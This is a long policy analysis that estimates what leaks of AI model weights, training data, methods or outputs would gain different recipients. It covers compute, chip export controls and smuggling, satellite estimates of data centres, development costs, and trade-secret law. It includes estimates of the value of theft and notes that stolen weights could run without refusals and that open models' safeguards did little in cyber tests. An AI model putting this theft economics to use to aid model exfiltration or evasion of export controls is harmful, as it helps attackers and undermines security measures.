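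Researchers who leave a lab can take a lot of useful know-how with them, as the founding of Mistral suggests. A former DeepMind researcher and two former Meta researchers who had worked on LLaMA founded the company in 2023. That September, it released its first model, which beat a Llama 2 model nearly twice the size in the company's own tests. The founders didn't need Meta's weights or files, because they knew how to train such a model and investors paid for the chips and staff. Meta had also published much about its methods, so the founders' know-how doesn't fully explain their success, but a team without their experience would probably have needed longer.

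### When others learn that something works

The four months between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 give some idea of how much it helps other developers to know that a method exists. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later and released R1 on 20 January 2025, the same day that Moonshot presented a reasoning model.

OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret, but it said that it had used reinforcement learning, and it published graphs in which o1's scores rose with more training and with more time to think. Competitors therefore knew which approach to try and that using more compute on it would improve results, so they didn't have to spend months on other ideas that might have failed.

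The four months understate how long DeepSeek needed to develop R1 from scratch. It had published its main reinforcement learning method in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, and had already used it to improve a model's mathematics. Reuters had been reporting on a secret reasoning project at OpenAI since November 2023, so competitors may have had an early hint. If DeepSeek also trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, as American officials allege, that would have shortened the work further.

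Still, given the dates, stealing o1's complete method on the day OpenAI announced the model could have saved DeepSeek about four months at most. The same theft a year earlier could have helped far more, because DeepSeek might then have released a reasoning model before OpenAI did.

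## Compute: what can be hidden, and why it cannot be copied

DeepSeek could not have used even the complete method behind o1 without chips to train on. A leak does not give a rival more compute, because each additional chip has to be manufactured.

Information about compute can leak, and some of it is worth having. The number of FLOP in a training run, for example, fits in one line. Suppose a rival learns that the hypothetical 1-trillion-parameter model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and guesses from its price and speed that about 50 billion parameters are active. Rearranging the rule of six gives the amount of training text:

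tokens = 6 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 5 × 10¹⁰) = 2 × 10¹³, or 20 trillion

If a rival learns how a company divided its compute budget between a larger model and more training text, it still needs its own chips to use that knowledge.

### A chip design without a factory

Chip secrets like the ones Linwei Ding took from Google can help engineers design a better chip, but someone still has to manufacture it. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes research on AI risk. AI chips also need very fast memory, which the United States has banned companies from selling to China since December 2024. Only about 16% of the AI chips that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, produced in 2026 use Chinese-made memory. The rest depend on stockpiles,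 smuggling or slower substitutes.

Huawei already has its own designs, so its output is a good guide to what a design is worth without the best factories. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, which together would give it about 99 times Huawei's output. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would have 11 times as much memory but only about 11% of Nvidia's output. A stolen Nvidia design might raise the compute per gigabyte, but Chinese factories would have to make it with older processes that fit fewer transistors into the same area.

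Chinese chips also come with worse software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says the software is bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Stolen code could help improve the software, but it would not relieve the memory shortage.

### What satellites can see

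A modern AI data centre produces so much heat that most of its cooling equipment has to stand outside or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the institute looks for these units in satellite images, along with rows of backup generators and a substation that connects the site to the grid. It then estimates the power of the computers inside:

computing power in watts = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

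The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Dividing the result by the power that each chip and its share of the server use gives an approximate number of chips.

The institute counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and used its model to estimate their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed how much water the towers could circulate, which implies almost exactly the same capacity. Companies need such permits partly because diesel generators pollute the air, and many local governments publish the permits online.

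The method can also produce large errors. The institute first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Some Amazon buildings house tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. The institute's analysis suggests that four-fifths of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

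In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%. Owners haven't necessarily hidden the rest, because Epoch started with large American sites and thinks it has missed many data centres below 100 megawatts. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis has a similar model and sells the results, so a competitor could buy estimates of a developer's sites.

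Large purchases are also hard to conceal. Suppliers report their sales, local partners boast about contracts, and Elon Musk has posted on X about his company's data centres. When Epoch AI can't tell which chips are in a building, it infers them from estimates of what the owner has bought.

### What the chips are doing

Satellite images show much less about how a company uses its chips. Epoch AI notes that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from cloud companies, often under secret arrangements for particular sites. An outsider may know the size of a data centre without knowing whose models run there, let alone how the tenant divides its chips between training, failed experiments and paying customers. Epoch AI's data-centre database includes estimates of power, chips and cost, but not of the compute used to train any closed model of 2026.

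The time a training run takes depends on the number of chips, their speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed the run actually achieves:

training time = FLOP / (chips × speed × utilisation)

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. On 10,000 chips of that speed, at 40% utilisation, the hypothetical run takes 6 × 10²⁴ / (10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days. On 2,000 chips it takes about 87 days. At 30% utilisation, roughly what the Olmo 3 and Apertus runs achieved, those times would be about 23 and 116 days.

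The formula gives an outsider only an upper limit on the compute used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about as much compute as 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts that at 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so Colossus 2 must have the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, it could perform about 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 600 times the hypothetical run, but a model trained there might have used half of that or a thousandth of it.

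A developer can fairly easily keep secret the exact amount of compute it used to train a model, because few people outside the training team need the figure and no one can work it out exactly from the finished model. But competitors can see a very large data center under construction many months before it opens, and can guess that its owner plans a larger model.

### Buying and smuggling

A rival that wants more compute has to get its own chips or use someone else's. Chinese companies have done both, mostly with American technology. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. In late 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best, under government licences granted case by case.

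Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. If they were all as fast as the H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, they would provide 11 times the compute of Horinger. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. 80,000 Hours reports that Beijing had told its AI companies to hold off in order to protect China's own chip industry. It adds that Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 to use for AI. These cards, normally used for gaming and design, fall just under the export limits.

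Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. Epoch AI puts the cost of servers and networking at about $26 billion per gigawatt, so that sum would equip a data centre of about 96 megawatts, more than half the size of Horinger. But the $2.5 billion includes more than AI servers, and the charges cover attempts as well as anything that arrived. Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* says smugglers are believed to have taken about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in 2025. The two figures can't be compared directly. Either would be a lot of chips for one company, but a small part of what a large American developer buys in a year.

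Many suspected routes pass through Southeast Asia. Airvres, a Californian company with a Chinese parent, reportedly exported at least $5.6 billion of chips to two companies in Malaysia between April 2024 and February 2026. One was Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Reuters points out that Megaspeed could legally buy advanced chips for its data centres at the time, but not send them on to China.

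Enforcement seems to make a difference. After Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved to other routes, and customs records would not show it. Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but the company opposes a bill that would require such checks.

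### Renting and borrowing

A company can train a model on chips that it rents in another country. 80,000 Hours calls renting China's biggest channel for getting compute. Tencent rents advanced chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented compute is in Malaysia and Singapore.

In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. If each server held eight chips as fast as an H100, the cluster could have trained the hypothetical model in about 72 days. The weights, at 2 terabytes or less, would have fit on one of the drives, but the chips would have stayed in Malaysia.

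Developers can also use a competitor's compute through its API, since the competitor's chips generate every answer. 80,000 Hours cites a claim by Anthropic that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. If each message contained 2,000 tokens and Claude needed as much calculation per token as the hypothetical model, the total would be about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or only 0.5% of one pretraining run. The Straits Times notes that distillation doesn't remove the need for advanced chips.

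### The rule of November 2026

For years, the United States had allowed the rental of advanced chips. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but did not replace it for another year and a half.

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the replacement rule. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November and formally abolished the earlier rule's export control on certain model weights.

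Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and 758 H100s exceed the limit (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

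The table applies the training-time formula to a cluster at that limit and to others, assuming 10¹⁵ operations a second per H100 and 40% utilisation.

| Cluster | H100s or equivalent | Time for the hypothetical run |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to run a stolen copy of the model | 16 | 30 years |
| Limit in the November rule | 758 | 229 days |
| Rented servers in Malaysia | About 2,400 | 72 days |
| Large cluster | 10,000 | 17 days |
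| Horinger | 81,000 | 2 days, in theory |
| Colossus 2 | About 1.2 million | 4 hours, in theory |

The last two rows are unrealistic because developers can't divide one training run efficiently among so many chips, but they could use the remaining chips for other work. The limit still leaves a Chinese company enough chips to train a large model in less than eight months, if it rents everything the data centre is allowed to offer and needs only one attempt. This would seriously handicap a developer competing at the frontier, because its model would be most of a year out of date when finished and it would have no chips left for experiments.

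The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned recipients. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Chip factories will find it harder to make advanced chips for Chinese designers, which closes another way around China's lack of good factories.

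Sellers must now ask data centres who their customers are and who owns those customers. If a data centre refuses to answer, the law presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule covers chips already installed abroad if the owner later rents them to Chinese companies. Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

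The rule has at least one large gap. Its text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody exports the chips in them. A Chinese company could therefore still rent compute in Texas that it can no longer easily rent in Malaysia. Enforcement may also end up in court. BIS now claims that its rules have banned some of these rentals since 2023, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

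The controls could also loosen again. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that, in the week of the announcement, Trump suggested China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when newer chips have overtaken them. China has threatened countermeasures, which NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* says could include its controls on rare earths and other minerals.

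### If everything else leaked

Compute is arguably the only lasting advantage. If every secret about weights, data and methods leaked, the developer with the most chips would still have those chips, so it could train larger models, try more ideas and run more copies of its models than anyone else.

The United States has far more AI compute than China. 80,000 Hours puts the American stock at roughly 16 times China's, and American production at about 50 times China's. The gap in stock is smaller because China gets so many of its chips from abroad. By the end of 2027, American chips will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute. These ratios are rough and depend on whether a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents counts as Chinese.

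Yet the best Chinese models are only about six months behind the best American ones. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute should reach that result log₃(16), or about two and a half, years later. At sixfold a year, the lag should still be about a year and a half. 80,000 Hours cites researchers who expected a lag of 13 months from compute alone, about twice the actual one.

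One reason is that companies, rather than countries, train models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, which 10,000 chips could provide in four weeks. China has many times that number of chips, though its companies must share them and also need them for experiments and customers. Meanwhile, much of the American stock serves a far larger number of users and isn't used for training.

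Followers also get help from the leaders' published research, departing staff and model outputs. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap, as much as quadrupling China's chips would. That estimate is probably too high, because it would account for the entire difference between 13 months and six and a half, leaving nothing for better engineering or anything else Chinese companies do well.

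Developers must also keep adding compute to stay ahead. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a developer that opened the world's largest data centre and then stopped building would have a quarter of the record capacity 14 months later. Government policy can also shrink the American lead faster than theft could. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more compute than it could produce until 2028 or 2029.

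Compute is probably the most durable advantage, but it doesn't keep a particular capability exclusive for long. A company with a few thousand chips can eventually train a model that matches today's best, especially if the methods have leaked. But those chips aren't enough to serve hundreds of millions of customers, or to run a hundred large experiments at once to work out how to design the next model.

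## How to estimate what a given leak changes

The same leak can save a company with a few thousand chips most of a year, barely help a company with a million, and be useless to a gang with none. An estimate therefore has to start from a particular leak and a particular recipient. It takes six steps:

1. Establish exactly what got out. "Stolen source code", for example, may mean a harness or a complete training system.
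2. List what the recipient already has, including chips, money, staff, data and models.
3. Find its scarcest input, which is whatever would still hold it back if it had plenty of everything else.
4. Work out which costs the leak removes for this recipient.
5. Estimate how long the gain lasts, counting from the day the recipient can use the material.
6. Compare the result with what the recipient could have had anyway from open-weight models and published papers. The leak changes only the difference.

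The fourth step needs cost figures, and people often misread the best-known one.

### What it costs to develop a model

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining cost $5.328 million, preparing the model for longer inputs cost $238,000, and post-training cost $10,000. Many people have quoted the total as the price of building such a model, although it leaves out the earlier research and experiments.

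Epoch AI estimated in a 2025 study that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running models for users. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released took only about 10% of the $5 billion. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch AI also guessed that OpenAI had spread its research costs over two years. If OpenAI had not spread them, its total would fall to $4 billion, but final runs would still be only about 12% of it.

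*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeats the calculation for two Chinese companies, using the spending they published when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. Their share of the arithmetic is probably higher than their share of the money, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

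Staff are the other large cost. Epoch AI broke down the development costs of four older models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Chips, servers and networking made up 47–67% of the total, research staff 29–49% (including equity) and energy 2–6%. Dollar amounts go out of date quickly. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

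These proportions give a rough development cost for the hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters:

| Part | Cost | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | $11 million | Olmo 3's price and efficiency |
| Experiments and other research compute | $79 million | The final run is 12% of compute spending, as at Z.ai |
| Research staff | $60 million | Staff are 40% of the total |
| Total | $150 million | |

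With the highest and lowest shares above, the total could be from $70 million to $225 million, plus the cost of expert data and licences. The cost of the final run is also uncertain. Denain and Wu assume that chips rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour and that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of the chips' theoretical speed, which would put the run at $7 million to $34 million.

### Three recipients

The rich laboratory already has a model about as good as the leaked one. It is roughly the size of OpenAI, whose data centres can power about 1.7 million chips, Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. At that rate, OpenAI would spend $11 million in about two hours. The rich laboratory therefore needs good new ideas more than it needs money for another training run.

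The start-up has 2,000 chips, which cost about $35 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. That is a realistic number for a serious developer. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2,016 for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, which has 300 billion parameters. V3's pretraining took 3.7 days per trillion tokens, or about 55 days in total. At the same efficiency, training the hypothetical model would take the start-up a little over 100 days. The start-up has enough chips for one large run but very few left over for experiments, so compute is its scarcest input.

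The criminal group matches RAND's third level of attacker, with ten people and $1 million. Its whole budget would rent 500,000 chip-hours, enough to complete about 9% of the pretraining run. The group can run or adapt a model, but it can't pretrain a large one, no matter what instructions it obtains.

### Five leaks compared

The estimates in the table depend on these assumptions:

- A: The leaked model is the hypothetical one, and it is as good as the best closed model on the day of the leak.
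- B: Each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at 30% utilisation and costs $2 an hour.
- C: The rich laboratory can set aside 10,000 chips immediately.
- D: The start-up has pretrained small models and can pay for its chips for at least a year.
- E: The criminal group has one or two people who have run and adapted large models.
- F: The leaked outputs are 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each, like those Anthropic described.
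- G: The leaked data has a compute multiplier of 2 over public data, but only 1.2 over the rich laboratory's own.
- H: The leaked methods have a compute multiplier of 3 over published ones, but only 1.2 over the rich laboratory's own. The gains from data and methods multiply fully.
- I: Times for preparation and adaptation are guesses.

| Leak | Recipient | What it can build | What it still lacks | How soon | Assumptions |
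|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Rich laboratory | Little that it doesn't have | The methods behind the model | Days | A, C, I |
| Weights | Start-up | A private service with up to 125 copies, or a specialised version | The means to develop a successor | 1–4 weeks | A, D, I |
| Weights | Criminal group | Up to three copies for a year, without refusals | New versions, and data to improve the model | 1–4 weeks | A, B, E, I |
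| Outputs | Rich laboratory | Small improvements in particular skills | A general advantage | 1–2 months | F, I |
| Outputs | Start-up | An open-weight model that is better at coding or reasoning | The leaked model's broad knowledge | 1–2 months | D, F, I |
| Outputs | Criminal group | A small model that imitates ordinary answers | Examples of anything the original refused to do | 1–2 months | E, F, I |
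| Data | Rich laboratory | Its next model with a sixth less compute | Little | Its next training run | G |
| Data | Start-up | A model as good as the leaked one | The methods, so it needs three times the compute | 347 days | A, B, D, G, H |
| Data | Criminal group | Nothing large, though it could sell the data | Chips and a training team | Never on its own | B, E |
| Methods | Rich laboratory | Its next few models with a sixth less compute | Little | Its next training run | H |
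| Methods | Start-up | A model as good as the leaked one | The data, so it needs twice the compute | 231 days | A, B, D, G, H |
| Methods | Criminal group | Perhaps a better harness for an open-weight model | Chips for anything larger | Weeks | E, I |
| Everything except compute | Rich laboratory | A next model that combines the best of both developers' work | Little | 23 days for a full run | A, B, C |
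| Everything except compute | Start-up | A working service, then its own version trained from scratch | Chips for the experiments behind a successor | Days for the service, 116 days for the run | A, B, D, I |
| Everything except compute | Criminal group | The same as with the weights, but with code that works immediately | Chips to train with | Days | A, B, E, I |

The most valuable leak depends on the recipient. If the rich laboratory spends $1 billion a year on training, methods that save a sixth of its compute are worth about $167 million a year for as long as they stay ahead of its own. The weights would save it almost nothing. The start-up gains far more from the weights, because they let it skip a run that would occupy all its chips for four months. The weights are the only leak the criminal group can use directly.

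Training on the leaked outputs is quick and cheap. The start-up could train a model with 50 billion active parameters on all 32 billion tokens in under five hours, so it would spend most of its one or two months preparing the data and testing the results. But the resulting model would be weaker than the one it learned from. In figures collected in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on graduate-level science questions, while a student model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 7 billion scored 49.1%. Anson Ho tentatively concludes in the essay that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

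Even if everything except compute leaks, the start-up would have trouble building the next model. Repeating the developer's $79 million of experiments and other research would take 39.5 million chip-hours, or more than two years on 2,000 chips. The start-up could use the stolen records to decide which old experiments to skip, but it would need to run new ones to build a better model.

These results also depend heavily on the size of the leaked model. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, almost the same as for the hypothetical model. It estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, but calls that figure speculative. If the start-up had everything except compute, it would need three and a half years and about $120 million to repeat a run that large. Pretraining from scratch would make no sense, but the start-up could still run stolen weights if they fitted on its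 chips.

### How long the gain lasts

The start-up and the criminal group don't need to steal weights if they can wait for an equally good open-weight model. The average wait has recently been between four and seven months, depending on what researchers measure:

| Source | Published | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
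| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months |

For the May estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day and looked for the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. Because test scores are uncertain, it counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of calculations with resampled scores. If the open model's best estimate had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months. Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers sometimes don't release their best models.

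The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated company networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on the short tasks. On a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company.

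Neither model had caught up with the large jump in cyber capability that AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and AISI warned that its results couldn't be used to predict whether later open-weight models would. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate, from October, of a six-to-seven-month gap for GLM-5.3. This may mean the gap has widened again, but Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

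A thief's advantage is shorter than the lag if the stolen model is already on sale:

remaining advantage = lag − age of the model when stolen − time needed to start using it

Suppose the criminal group steals a model on its release day and needs a month to set it up. If the lag is four to seven months, the group's advantage lasts three to six months. If the model had already been out for three months, the advantage would last three months at most. If the group stole the model three months before release, its age would count as minus three months, and the advantage would last six to nine months.

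What the group can do with the stolen model in that time depends on how much better it is than freely available models, since it adds only what they can't yet do. In AISI's tests of GLM-5.2, which is freely available, the safeguards did little to limit its use, and a long run on a simulated network cost about $46, compared with $85 for the closed models it roughly matched. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, also freely available, could turn published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

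Methods usually last longer. At the historical pace of progress, others need about a year to make up for a multiplier of 3, or about seven months at Epoch AI's faster central estimate. They may also catch up sooner by using public information. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and a small academic team built a similar system within seven months when only the main features of AlphaFold 2's design were public. Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that the academics' system scored 80.3% in a standard competition and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. If AlphaFold 2's complete methods had leaked at the start, the academics would have saved several months and perhaps matched its score.

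### Two combinations worth more than their parts

If preparation and post-training add a month, a start-up needs about a year with only the leaked data and nearly nine months with only the leaked methods. In either case, an equally good open-weight model will probably appear first. With both leaks, the start-up needs less than five months. If open models lag by seven months, it finishes about two months ahead of them, so two leaks that are each nearly useless for this purpose become useful together. If the lag is only four months, the start-up finishes too late even with both.

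The result is sensitive to assumption H because, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the gains from separate improvements often overlap. If the data and methods together had a multiplier of 4 instead of 6, a start-up with only the methods could finish in about six months, and the data would add much less.

Weights and practice tasks are also more useful together. Suppose a developer has 10,000 reinforcement learning tasks suited to its own model. If only the tasks leak, and the start-up's weaker model passes each one 1% of the time, it will fail all 16 of its attempts on about 8,500 of them and learn nothing from those. With the weights alone, the start-up has a strong model but must buy or write suitable tasks to improve it. With both, it can continue the developer's post-training immediately.

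The start-up can also afford the compute. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that MiniMax's reinforcement learning for its M1 model used 512 chips for three weeks and cost about $530,000. M1 has slightly fewer active parameters than the hypothetical model. The start-up would still need working training code and graders, and would have to hire someone who understood them or learn by trial and error.

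### Common mistakes

A common mistake is to count the developer's costs as the thief's gain. The hypothetical model may have cost $150 million to develop, but a start-up that steals it gains a few months, because it could have downloaded a slightly older model for free. The theft doesn't save the start-up $150 million, because it could never have spent that much. The developer's loss is a separate question and depends on whether customers leave or competitors catch up.

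People also misread the lag itself. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. The published lags all measure the first, so a four-month lag doesn't guarantee that open-weight models will match today's best closed model in four months, particularly after a sudden jump. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

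An outdated view of what is freely available can also distort the estimate. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. The claim about R1 is surely exaggerated, but the open alternatives have clearly become more useful. A leak that would have transformed a start-up in January 2025 might save it only a few months in late 2026.

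### What the AI 2027 forecast tried to quantify

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to estimate the effect of particular thefts and pointed to a more quantitative study, Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025). It supplements AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the following few years. Dean used RAND's five security levels to forecast how well leading American and Chinese developers would protect their weights and algorithmic secrets through the end of 2027.

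Dean considered a developer's weights secure at a given level if the developer had a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of that level from stealing them within two months. For secrets, he imagined ranking everything the developer learned in the past month by usefulness and taking the top 10 kilobytes, a few pages of text. The developer fails if more than 1 kilobyte of that gets out. Dean compared that 1 kilobyte with about 2 terabytes for the weights and wrote that stealing secrets requires around a million times less data, but his figures give a ratio of 2 billion.

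He also estimated how many people could leak the secrets. In his forecast, the number of employees with broad access at the leading American company rose from about 1,000 to about 2,000 in 2026, before strict separation cut it to 200 and then 100 in 2027. He assumed that 0.5% of them were spies or under coercion, roughly the share among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project, rising to 1% in 2026. If each of 200 employees independently had a 0.5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 100 employees, it would be about 39%.

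Nobody can yet check Dean's most important prediction, that China will steal the leading American model in early 2027. He expected American companies to reach level 3 for weights in 2026, which agrees with the outside estimate that they are roughly there. Many of his other numbers are harder to test, because a company can't objectively rank its secrets by usefulness and doesn't know how many of its employees are spies.

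Dean's security levels and staff numbers mostly concern how likely a leak is and how much gets out. They help with the first step of the procedure, but a leak's effect also depends on who receives it. In his scenario, China is about six months behind when it steals the weights, and its national AI programme has the chips to use them. The same theft by a country with 2,000 chips would have a much smaller effect.

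## What the law protects and what it makes developers disclose

A developer that discovers a leak can sue to recover some of its loss, usually under trade-secret law in the United States. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies sue over trade secrets partly because other kinds of intellectual property protect so little of their technology.

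Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily find it out, and if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The Act prohibits acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation or persuading someone to break a promise of confidentiality. But anyone may discover the same thing independently or by reverse engineering, which means buying a product and working out how it functions.

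A competitor may therefore guess a model's architecture from its speed and test scores, but may not pay an employee to reveal it. Most components are easy to classify this way, but a model's answers are harder because the developer sells them to anyone with an account.

### Weights, methods and data

Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, considers it clear that the weights of frontier models and the private methods used to train them can be trade secrets. Both are expensive to develop, and companies guard them. Keeping weights on restricted servers helps a company show in court that it took reasonable measures to protect them. Its case is weaker if its engineers paste a training recipe into an open chat channel.

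Sharing a secret with the wrong party can end its protection. In January 2026, a federal judge dismissed a woman's claim that OpenAI took ideas she had developed in its public AI tool. By using the tool, she had given the ideas to a company with no duty to keep them confidential. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* warns that an employee who uses a personal account for company work could undermine the employer's claim in the same way.

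A developer also needs evidence that someone took the secret. National Law Review's *Texas Court of Appeals Affirms Business Court’s Denial of Trade Secret Injunction* describes a dispute between two driverless-truck companies, CreateAI and Bot Auto. Bot Auto, founded by CreateAI's former chief executive, completed a driverless trip within about 15 months of its launch. The court held that suspicion and a rival's rapid success did not justify an injunction. CreateAI could not claim its sensor layout as a secret because it had shown the layout to investors in a public presentation. CreateAI also accused Bot Auto of copying how it labelled training data, but the court found the two companies' approaches too different. By the same reasoning, the four months between o1 and R1 would not be enough to prove that DeepSeek stole anything.

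Know-how is the hardest kind of secret to protect in court. In June 2026, a judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI for the second time. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she distinguished asking new employees about their past work from encouraging them to steal trade secrets.

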